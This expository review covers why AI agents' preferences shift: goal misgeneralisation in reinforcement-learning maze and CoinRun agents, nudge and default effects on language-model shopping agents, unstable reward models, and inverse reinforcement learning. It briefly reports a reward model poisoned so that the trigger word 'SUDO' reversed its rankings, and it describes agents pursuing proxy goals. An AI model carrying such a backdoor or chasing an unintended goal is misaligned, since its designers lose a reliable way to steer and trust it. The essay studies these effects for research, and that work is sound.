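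In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents follow an object's colour or its shape. Shrinking the maze image to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore designed a simpler 5-by-5 maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours.

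Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed. Each had trained for 10 million steps so that its behaviour would settle. The differences were between fully trained agents, unlike policy churn, which happens between updates during training.

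Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation begins with how the agent receives the image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either grid. The table shows what each kind of agent would detect on a black background:

| Objects on offer | Agent that relies on the green grid | Agent that relies on the red grid |
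|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem and red line | Only the gem | Both, and the line matches its training goal |
| Yellow gem and green line | Both, and the line matches its training goal | Only the gem |

An agent that relies on the green grid would choose the gem in the first test and the line in the second. To an observer, it would seem to choose by colour in one test and by shape in the other.

The researchers tested this by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offering them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both grids. An agent's preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. The choice of grid is therefore an important part of the explanation, but not all of it. One agent, for example, preferred the green line to the red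 line but the red line to the yellow gem.

Some preferences were very rare. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, which is visible in all three grids, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a few seeds would almost certainly miss such an agent.

Choice rates in these mazes also need a baseline, because an agent can step on one object on its way to another. When the researchers made one object invisible, agents still reached it first about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated a rate of 80% as a full preference.

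These results affect how confident we can be in Brown and Young's findings. Brown and Young argue that their many related training histories largely substitute for repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, such as the greater strength of shape. It is less convincing for single agents, such as the one trained on red diamonds, because another seed might have produced a different preference.

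### The cheese and the corner

Location can acquire value, just as colour or shape can. The maze agent that sometimes ignores the cheese trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses this agent as an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Getting lost in new mazes would instead be a failure of capability.

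Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new situations, and another goal must coincide with the rewarded one during training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn the other goal when it is easier to learn or offers more frequent feedback.

In one version of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The agent's actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the critic valuing a location and the actor moving right. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests but learned to collect keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although this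 delayed their reward.

Mini and colleagues studied when the cheese agent goes to the cheese by running it in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the top-right area and the path forked between the cheese and the corner. Of 11 measurements of each maze, six helped to predict the agent's choice on their own, and all six were distances from the cheese to either the fork or the corner. The shorter these distances were, the more likely the agent was to reach the cheese.

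The final analysis used three of the six. The table shows how accurately different combinations predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese:

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Straight line from cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| The same, plus steps from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus straight line from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
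| All three | 82.4% |

The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner was the most useful measurement for predicting the agent's choice. The number of steps from the fork to the corner did not help on its own. An agent that attached fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounted both by delay would choose based on the number of steps to each, and the straight-line distance should not matter once those numbers are known. In training, the cheese was always close to the corner, so the agent may pursue cheese more readily in mazes that resemble those where it earned rewards.

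The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is harder to interpret because it usually rises with the number of steps (the correlation is 0.886). The first published version of Mini and colleagues' analysis used four distances and was right 83.3% of the time, compared with a baseline of 69.1%. A reader objected that when predictors are this closely related, even the sign of an estimated effect can be misleading. One of the four effects did look odd, since the agent seemed more likely to reach the cheese when the fork was further from the corner.

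The researchers accepted that the odd effect was probably a statistical artefact and tested the others. They fitted a model with all six useful distances to 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the effects of the three distances in the final analysis kept the same sign in every split. These effects also kept their signs in 200 models built from random subsets of the six distances.

However, an effect can have a stable sign without being separate from a related effect. The straight-line distance from the fork adds less than a percentage point to the accuracy once the other two distances are included. Mini and colleagues state that their conclusions held in a second set of 10,000 mazes, but in an earlier account of the analysis, the researchers reported that leaving out this distance did not reduce accuracy in the second set. They described their confidence in the effect as low.

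Results from other networks are mixed too. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with the cheese in top-right areas of different sizes. In all 13, more steps to the cheese and a greater distance between the cheese and the corner each made the agent less likely to reach it. A greater straight-line distance from the fork had this effect in only nine networks, no effect in three, and the opposite effect in one.

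The best evidence about path length comes from editing mazes. When the researchers made the path to the cheese longer but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became much less likely to take that path. Changing the straight-line distance without changing the path length is harder, and their few attempts had mixed results.

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues also found 11 of 128 channels whose activity followed the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced this activity with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the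 network must track it as well.

In a different edit, the researchers recorded how the cheese changed the network's activity and subtracted that change. The agent then became much less likely to go to the cheese, and in most mazes it behaved as if the cheese were not there. The edit may therefore have changed what the agent detected rather than how much it valued cheese. The researchers also strengthened the pull of the corner by adding the activity associated with it, and the two edits worked together. This suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately.

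### Inconsistent, or consistent about something else

Whether these agents are inconsistent depends on how an observer describes their options. An agent that relies on the green grid chooses a yellow gem over a red line and a green line over the yellow gem. These choices fit one ranking, with the green line first, the yellow gem second and the red line last, so the agent has a stable preference, though for something its designers did not have in mind. An observer who describes the same options as a choice between colour and shape would see the preference reverse.

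Brown and Young's results suggest that this is common among their agents. They calculated how closely the best possible scores could fit each agent's choices. Scoring all 24 objects separately gave an average loss of 0.092, scoring only features gave 0.125, and treating the options as equally likely gave 0.368. Adding a value for colour to a value for shape therefore gives 88% of the improvement over equal chances that is possible with separate object scores. The remaining 12% comes from preferences for particular combinations, such as liking red crosses more than an agent's values for red and for crosses would predict.

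The case for the cheese agent is weaker. If its options are "cheese" and "corner", it reverses its preference from maze to maze. If the cheese counts as a different option at each distance, one rule might cover all the choices. But enough added detail can make any behaviour look consistent, so the rule must be short and must predict choices in new mazes. A rule based on three distances partly meets this standard, removing 38% of the errors made by always predicting "cheese".

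The agent might also change its preference within a single maze. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the fork, but the route to the corner passes within two squares of the cheese, on the other side of a wall. An agent whose attraction to the cheese depends on straight-line distance might set off for the corner, come close to the cheese, and turn back to fetch it. It would have saved steps by choosing the cheese at the fork. An agent that values both goals and discounts by the number of steps would not turn back, because the route to the cheese gets longer as the agent walks towards the corner.

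The data on 5,239 mazes cannot settle this, because they contain only one choice per maze. Researchers would have to start the agent at several points along the same route and see whether it still heads for the same goal. The researchers who analysed the cheese agent suspect that its priorities change with its position. They also describe an alternative in which its preferences are consistent. In this account, the agent gains some value from each step it spends near the corner and a fixed amount from the cheese, but does not anticipate that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubt this would predict its behaviour well.

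The remedy for an unintended preference, consistent or not, is to separate the features during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In the mazes, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. This also helped, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

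## How presentation changes the choices of language-model agents

Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour because of salience in learning. Salience in presentation comes from the order, labels, default or wording of options whose worth stays the same. An agent shopping on a website meets many changes in presentation, because the site determines which product is listed first, has a badge or is already selected. Behavioural economists call such a change a nudge if it steers choices without removing options or noticeably altering what they cost.

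### Measuring the shift

To measure an effect of presentation, a researcher compares how often an agent chooses the same option in matched displays, which differ in only one respect. Suppose an agent chooses between two pairs of headphones, P and Q, 100 times in each of six displays. The table shows how often it picks P:

| Display | P listed first | Q listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 40% | 55% |
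| "Best seller" label on P | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| "Best seller" label on Q | 45% | 15% | 30% |

Without a label, moving P from second place to first raises its share by 30 percentage points. This is a preference reversal, since the agent usually picks whichever pair comes first. Adding the label to P raises its average share by 25 points, with a standard error of about 4 points. Moving the label from Q to P raises it by 50 points. Studies may report the effect of either adding or moving a label, so their effect sizes are not always comparable.

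The shift also depends on how close the options are in value. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label can act as a constant b that adds to the score of the labelled option:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B + b)

With b = 2, the label raises A's share from 50% to 88% if the scores are equal. If the scores differ by 3, the same label raises A's share from 5% to 27% when A is the worse option, and from 95% to 99% when A is the better one. The average shift is then 13 points instead of 38. An agent can therefore seem to resist nudges only because the test used unequal products.

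### Agents in an online shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models in a simulated online shop. Each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add the better product to its cart. It wrote out its reasoning before every action. The two products in each of the 50 pairs came from the same category, with ratings within 10 percentage points and prices within 50% of each other.

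The researchers placed one of ten messages under the first product's title or the second's, or added no message. Some messages claimed popularity or expert approval, and others mentioned scarcity, a drawback or an incentive such as free shipping. They then repeated the experiment with pairs of products that had equal ratings, and edited the pages to make the prices equal too before running it again.

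The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to a product's chance of being chosen:

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Seen first | Message | Message, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | −10.0 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 88.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
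| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | −9.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 9.0 | −35.4 | 0.7 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | −2.0 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 9.9 | – |

Most models relied heavily on ratings. When ratings were equal, many switched to price, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose to 93 points. When prices were also equal, the messages influenced choices much more. Cherep and colleagues interpret this as a simple hierarchy of rules, in which the agent uses one cue and moves to the next only if the products tie on the first.

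In a separate test, even making one product twice as expensive as the other had only a modest effect on choice. The agents seemed to respond to which product was cheaper and not to how much cheaper it was. This fits the hierarchy better than it fits a constant influence from the message, although a constant influence would also have more effect as the products became more alike.

Position also mattered more when the products were alike. It had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices with the original pairs, but the model favoured the second product by 47 points when ratings and prices were equal. It may have used position to break ties. GPT-4.1 Nano usually took the first product even when the second had a better rating or price, so tie-breaking does not explain its choices.

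Cherep and colleagues also asked 30 people to make 1,500 choices between the original pairs. Averaged over the four factors, people's choices shifted by about 7 points, compared with 13 to 31 points for the models. Much of this difference comes from ratings. An agent looking for the better product has good reason to use ratings, although the researchers note that they often track objective quality poorly. Nine of the 17 models responded less than people did when only the effect of the messages is compared. The shifts of 50 points or more occurred when ratings and prices were equal, a condition the human participants did not see.

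People can respond strongly to nudges such as defaults. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh found that making an option the default raised how often it was chosen from 51% to 88% for people and from 33% to 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Defaults and the sentence around them

The wording of a default can matter as much as its presence. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models in a game where four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The prompt gave a number as the model's choice for the round and added a sentence explaining that the model could change it. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, then calculated the default's net pull:

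net pull = P(default value, when it is the default) − P(same value, with no default)

If a model answers 26 with probability 0.02 when there is no default and 0.90 when 26 is the default, the net pull is the difference, 0.88.

A default of 26 is a useful test because nothing in the game recommends it. If all four players took 26 tokens, the total of 104 would exceed 92, the point beyond which the resource collapses. The table shows how often four of the models would answer 26 with each sentence:

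| Meaning of the added sentence | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value is preselected, but you can change it | 98% | 27% | 27% | 1% |
| The value is pre-filled; keep it or choose another | 92% | 88% | 90% | 0% |
| The value is shown by default; select any number you prefer | 97% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| The system suggests the value; choose your preferred number | 100% | 38% | 90% | 0% |

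Llama 3.3 did follow the default in some cases. When the default was 18, which is close to what a self-interested player should take if the others do the same, it answered 18 at least 99% of the time with three of the sentences. It never answered 18 with the sentence that invited it to select any number.

That sentence also had the lowest average net pull in this game (0.42, compared with 0.53 to 0.70) and in a second game about contributing to a public good (0.15, compared with 0.32 to 0.43). Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording affects default-following more than the choice of model does. Their averages are not enough to settle this, because in the first game the standard deviation across models and default values was about 0.4 for every sentence, larger than the 0.29 difference between the highest and lowest averages.

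### Does more reasoning help?

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*) tested whether reasoning protects agents from nudges by running 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on six language models, with reasoning either off or set to high, and used the shop's graphical interface. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. The shop either showed the products neutrally, preselected one, or labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

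Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, adapted the experiment to three decision models, which choose from a list of options without generating any text. Each model completed 600 runs, and a run took 5.8 seconds on average and cost about a tenth of a cent. The table shows how often agents in the two studies chose the target product:

| Agent | No nudge | Preselected | Satisfaction label |
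|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, reasoning off | 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Six language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Jev | 47% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 49% | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 48% | 99.4% | 96% |

Each product was the target in half of the runs, so an agent that always bought the same tomatoes would score 50%. The rates near 50% without a nudge therefore do not show that the agents were indifferent between the products. A rate of 98% with a nudge is more informative, because an agent can reach it only by choosing each product at least 96% of the time when it is the target.

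On average, reasoning made defaults less effective and the satisfaction label slightly more effective, but its effects differed greatly between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning lowered the share of preselected products from 84% to 48%, which removed the default's effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the share of labelled products from 91% to 99%.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which cues sway an agent instead of making it less susceptible. On average, agents that reasoned relied less on a preselected box and more on a label about customer satisfaction. But weighing the evidence better should have the same effect, because the label is relevant to choosing a product, while the box may mean nothing. Adding a labelled product with clearly worse reviews would show whether reasoning improves judgement or only makes agents follow labels more.

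The decision models followed defaults more than labels. Kaltenpoth and colleagues relate this to the fast, automatic thinking that psychologists contrast with deliberation. Yet the language models with reasoning off followed the label more often than the default, so a lack of written reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different task texts and browser set-ups. A decision model also picks one action at a time, and a preselected product may let it move to the next category without choosing.

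### Writing for machine readers

Sellers can also adapt their pages to agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, define a mecha-nudge as a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They measure influence by how much a text X helps a reader of type V to predict a decision Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

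H_V(Y) is the reader's uncertainty without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after reading it. Both are averages of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best predictor of that type gives to the actual decision. If an agent selects half of all listings, the uncertainty without the text is 1 bit. If a predictor that reads each listing always gives the actual decision a probability of 80%, 0.32 bits of uncertainty remain, so the listing contains 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits of usable information.

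The designer of a mecha-nudge looks for the change τ that solves this problem:

maximise I_M(τ(X) → Y_M), subject to I_H(τ(X) → Y_H) ≥ I_H(X → Y_H) − ε

M stands for machine readers and H for human readers. Y_M and Y_H are the decisions the designer wants from each, and ε is the largest acceptable loss of information for human readers.

Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure to more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each listing, and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B predicted those decisions. Listings created after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more machine-usable information than earlier ones, out of a possible increase of 0.355 bits. The 0.143-bit increase is equivalent to raising the predictor's typical probability for the actual decision from 78% to 86%. A survey found no clear change in the information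 that people could use.

AI-written text alone does not seem to explain the result, because rephrasing old listings with GPT-5-mini added only 0.018 bits. But the study is observational, so it cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended to influence agents.

More usable information means only that the agent's decisions are easier to predict, so the word "junk" can add information by making rejection more predictable. A mecha-nudge need not exploit a bias, since accurate product details also count as one if they help machines and don't harm people.

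### Bias or reasonable inference

A large response to a label can be rational even if the label is weak evidence. Suppose two products are equally likely to be the better one, and the "best seller" label is on the better product 60% of the time. An agent with no other evidence maximises its chance of being right by always choosing the labelled product. The label then raises the rate at which the agent chooses that product from 50% to 100%.

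Now suppose the other product has a higher rating, and that ratings independently identify the better product 80% of the time. The odds in favour of the higher-rated product are 4 to 1 from the rating and 1 to 1.5 from the label. Together they give it a 73% chance of being better, so the agent should choose that product despite the label. To detect a bias, researchers need to set a cue against stronger evidence or tell the agent that the cue is random.

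The findings can be sorted by what each cue tells the agent:

| Cue | What it can tell the agent | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a random order | Nothing about worth | A bias when it overrides real differences, as in GPT-4.1 Nano; possibly a tie-break when products are alike |
| Default | Sometimes an implied recommendation | A harmful response in the token game at 26; unclear for groceries |
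| "Best seller", expert approval or satisfaction label | Something about quality, if true | Possibly reasonable without better evidence |
| Free shipping or two for the price of one | A better offer | Not purely an effect of presentation |

In the online shop, the most effective of the ten messages said that Wirecutter, a product-review publication, had made the item its top pick. The second most effective offered two items for the price of one, which changes what the buyer gets. Cherep and colleagues' average message effect therefore combines the effects of nudges with those of real differences in value.

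Agents can also discount a cue when the prompt gives them a reason. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when the prompt stated that the user did not trust them, but agents followed them almost every time when it stated that the user valued them highly. These tests show that agents follow instructions about a cue, but they do not show that agents can recognise a misleading cue without help.

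Position is the clearest case of bias because the researchers randomised the order of the products. On a real website, the first result may be the most relevant, so an agent could have learned to favour it, a useful rule that fails when the order is random. The habit is still a problem if a user relies on the agent to compare the products.

### What reward training adds

None of these experiments compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Halimeh and colleagues switch reasoning on and off in models that have already finished training, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of reward either. They cite earlier work in which instruction tuning and alignment amplified biases, and they suggest training as a possible cause, as do Cherep and colleagues. The relative-value bias also appeared in Gemma 7B, which had only been pretrained, so at least one of these effects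 does not require reinforcement learning. The cause of the effects in the shopping and default experiments is not established.

Reward could produce a position effect if position predicted success in training. Suppose the correct answer comes first in 60% of a model's two-option questions. On questions the model cannot otherwise answer, picking the first option earns an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the second, so training strengthens the habit of picking the first. If the correct answer comes first half the time, either habit earns 0.5, and the reward neither favours a position habit nor removes an existing one.

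*ConsistRM* (2026) measured how consistently language models judge which of two answers is better when the answers swap places. A standard fine-tuning method (RFT) improved the consistency score by only 1.4, while the paper's own method, which trains for consistency, improved it by 5.3. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can leave most of a position effect in place, but the comparison does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other parts of training.

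*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan et al., 2026) explains why standard GRPO may not remove selection bias. GRPO treats different orders of the same question as unrelated prompts, so a model can earn a high reward in one order and a low reward in another without any penalty for the inconsistency itself.

Their method groups versions of a question that list the options in different orders, and adds a reward for choosing the same content in each. For questions with four options, it uses only five of the 24 possible orders, because using them all would take too much computation. When the model compares two answers, the method uses both orders. Each judgement then earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, apart from small adjustments for length and format. It also earns λ if the model makes the same choice in both orders and −λ if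 it does not. If λ is below 1, the correct choice always has the higher expected reward, however the model judges the other order, so the model cannot gain by being consistently wrong.

The method also compares each reward with the average over all the orders in the group instead of the average for one order. Changing this baseline does not by itself alter the average direction of the updates, so the consistency reward is probably the more important change. Zheng and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and report much less position and label bias across seven benchmarks, while overall performance stayed high. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce these effects when the reward penalises them, but this result does not show whether ordinary reinforcement learning causes them.

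### Rewards that change with the wording

The reward itself may depend on presentation. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues call a reward model unstable if it ranks two answers correctly but reverses the ranking after a change that alters neither the answers' meaning nor which one people prefer. They looked for changes that cause such reversals in four reward models.

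One method used GPT-4o to reword the parts of each answer that most affected its score, for up to 15 rounds. Another added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. The researchers also tested a reward model that others had poisoned during training. Adding the trigger word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

Liu and colleagues searched for changes that caused reversals, so their results do not show how often ordinary rewording causes them. Adding a warning also may not preserve meaning, because the warning is itself a claim about the answer. *reWordBench* (2025) provides broader evidence, finding that leading reward models lost substantial accuracy after minor changes to their inputs and sometimes did worse than random guessing.

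Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured the problem in models that score robots. They used 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of the robots' instructions. Each model scored a robot's progress from 1 to 5. Jeung and colleagues counted a contradiction if the same recording received a failing score of 1 or 2 with one wording and a successful score of 4 or 5 with another. The table shows the share of recordings with at least one contradiction:

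| Scoring model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Action reworded as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

These rates are high partly because each recording had about nine rewordings, and one disagreement was enough for the recording to count. For GPT-5.1, 30% of recordings had a contradiction in the last column, but only 10% of those rewordings changed the verdict on the original instruction. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, since the largest Qwen model did worse than the middle one. RoboReward-4B, which was trained specifically to score robots, was much more stable and also more accurate. Its developers created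 the dataset the recordings came from, so familiarity with the task may explain part of its advantage.

An unstable reward could teach a policy a preference reversal. Suppose a robot can perform behaviour A or behaviour B in response to an instruction. The reward model gives A a score of 5 under one wording of the instruction and 1 under another, but always gives B a 3. A policy that can distinguish the wordings earns the most reward by choosing A for the first and B for the second.

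If the policy cannot distinguish the two wordings, it learns from the average score. Let p be the share of training instructions with the wording that favours A. The average score for A is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which exceeds 3 only when p is more than half. Two robots could therefore learn opposite preferences because their instructions used the wordings in different proportions. If p is close to half, the value gap is so small that minor errors in the policy's estimates can flip its choice.

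Training with only one wording would hide the problem. The policy would choose consistently between A and B, but which one it preferred would depend on the wording the designers happened to use.

The evidence that inconsistent rewards make a trained model's choices inconsistent is indirect. Jeung and colleagues used scoring models to select the best of several recorded attempts. Models whose scores contained fewer contradictions selected attempts with more real progress, even when average scoring errors were similar. This shows that unstable scores can harm selection, but the researchers did not train a policy on them. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that inconsistent rewards lowered the quality of models trained with human feedback. Lower quality does not necessarily mean less consistent choices. To test the effect on consistency, researchers would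 have to train some copies of a model with stable rewards and others with unstable ones, then offer them all the same options in different wordings.

Developers can make the reward model more stable before using it. In *reWordBench*, training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases roughly halved its loss of accuracy on a difficult set of chat examples and made it more robust to other kinds of changes. Liu and colleagues corrected a reward model's scores using its internal activity, without changing its weights. On a dataset about harmless answers, this restored 81–100% of the rankings reversed by added phrases, but only about 20–65% of those reversed by rewording.

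Bias can also enter through the people whose comparisons train the reward model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this by changing how much the reward model learns from each comparison. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model with an added factor β:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

In this formula, r is an answer's reward and β is how reliably people choose the answer with the higher reward. When β is close to zero, the formula predicts a roughly 50% chance of choosing either answer whatever their rewards, so the comparison has little influence on the estimated rewards. The researchers lower β for comparisons they estimate are more likely to reflect a cognitive bias. In tests that paired a biased answer with an unbiased one, the resulting language model chose the unbiased answer more often.

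## Inferring and relying on learned preferences

Developers can use the Bradley–Terry formula to infer the rewards that would explain people's comparisons. An observer can infer an agent's rewards from its choices in the same way. The general method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a policy and covers sequences of actions as well as single choices. It needs a behavioural model, a rule that predicts the policy from the reward function. If this model is wrong about the agent's errors, the observer infers the wrong reward.

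In the transfer test, one agent chose an option worth 0.75 points over one worth 2.5 points 92% of the time. Suppose an observer estimates the options' values from these choices, assuming that the agent maximises reward apart from random slips and follows the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. From the odds of 92 to 8, the observer would conclude that the first option is worth 2.4 points more than the second, when it is worth 1.75 points less. More trials would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

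### A planner that gives in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, weigh several explanations of an agent's errors at once. Each explanation θ specifies what the agent wants, what it believes, how noisy its choices are, and how it discounts. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

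In one example, Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, comes close to a donut shop, and eats there instead. Another branch is slightly closer to her starting point, so someone who simply wanted donuts would have gone to that one. Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route if she plans naively, assuming that her later self will value the options as she does now.

For example, suppose donuts give Alice 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, when she regrets them, while the cafe gives her 4 on arrival and 4 one step later. With k = 1, her values are:

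| | From the start (shop 5 steps away, cafe 8) | Near the shop (shop 1 step away, cafe 4) | Without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut shop | 0.52 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Cafe | 0.84 | 1.47 | 8 |

Alice prefers the cafe when she sets off, but prefers the donuts once they are one step away. An observer who knows that she plans this way can infer that she values the cafe more than the donuts, since she set out for it. The difference cannot be too large, or she would have walked past the donut shop.

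Evans and colleagues then consider an agent that chooses donuts in two episodes and the cafe in one. A model that allows only for random errors infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as a slip. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, and this rises if very noisy behaviour is considered less likely from the start. Odds of about 1.4 to 1 are weak evidence, but their model at least avoids a confident mistake. It can also predict when the agent will choose donuts, whereas the random-error model treats future choices as close to unpredictable.

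The same path can have several explanations. Another agent, Beth, takes a long route to the cafe. She may have foreseen the temptation and avoided it, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. In one experiment, 120 participants gave their highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. However, they had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe, and the researchers had told them that the agent knew the facts.

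### What unlimited data cannot settle

Even an observer who knows exactly how an agent discounts may be unable to recover its reward function. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates non-exponential discounting with a gym example. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the later benefits give 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + kt. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

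The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this change. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

Now suppose an observer watches a naive agent that chooses by the softmax rule. These two reward functions produce exactly the same policy:

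| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Second reward function | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, buying scores 1 higher than going home at the start, and exercising scores 1 lower than going home after the purchase. Softmax probabilities depend only on these differences, so observing more choices cannot distinguish the two reward functions, even though they call for different advice. For an exponential planner with γ = 0.9, the full plan is worth 8.9 under the first reward function and is the best available. Under the second, the full plan is worth 0.1, while buying the membership and going straight home is worth 1.

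Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In nearly every environment where episodes must end within a fixed number of steps, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same policy in the observed agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds unless the agent's weight on a reward one step away equals the exponential planner's γ. Even then, the problem arises in some environments if the two discount functions differ at later steps. The result holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated agents that choose by the softmax rule.

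An observer of an exponential discounter cannot recover the exact rewards either, but all the reward functions that fit its policy have the same optimal plans at the agent's own γ. The ambiguity also does not matter if the observer only wants to predict the same agent in the same gym. Observing the agent in a different environment could reduce the ambiguity. For example, if the agent could refuse the benefits of exercise, it would accept them under the first reward function and be indifferent under the second.

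### Preferences or irrationality

In these examples, the observer knows something about how the agent turns rewards into choices. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that an observer cannot learn this from behaviour alone. Suppose an agent chooses donuts over salad 80% of the time. Three explanations fit its choices equally well: it likes donuts and usually chooses what it likes, it likes salad and usually chooses what it dislikes, or it has no preference and follows a habit.

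Favouring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Two changes of sign turn a program that maximises a reward into one that minimises the opposite reward, so the two descriptions are about equally short. The observer may want the explanation that the agent values its health but gives in to temptation, which is longer because it must also describe the bias. The observer therefore has to assume something about which choices are mistakes.

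One reply is that the same argument would make it impossible to discover the laws of physics. A theory with no laws and a complete list of events can fit any history of the universe, and the list can be described briefly as "whatever the usual laws would produce". Physicists reject such theories, so some reasonable standard of simplicity may also rule out the strange explanations of the agent's behavior.

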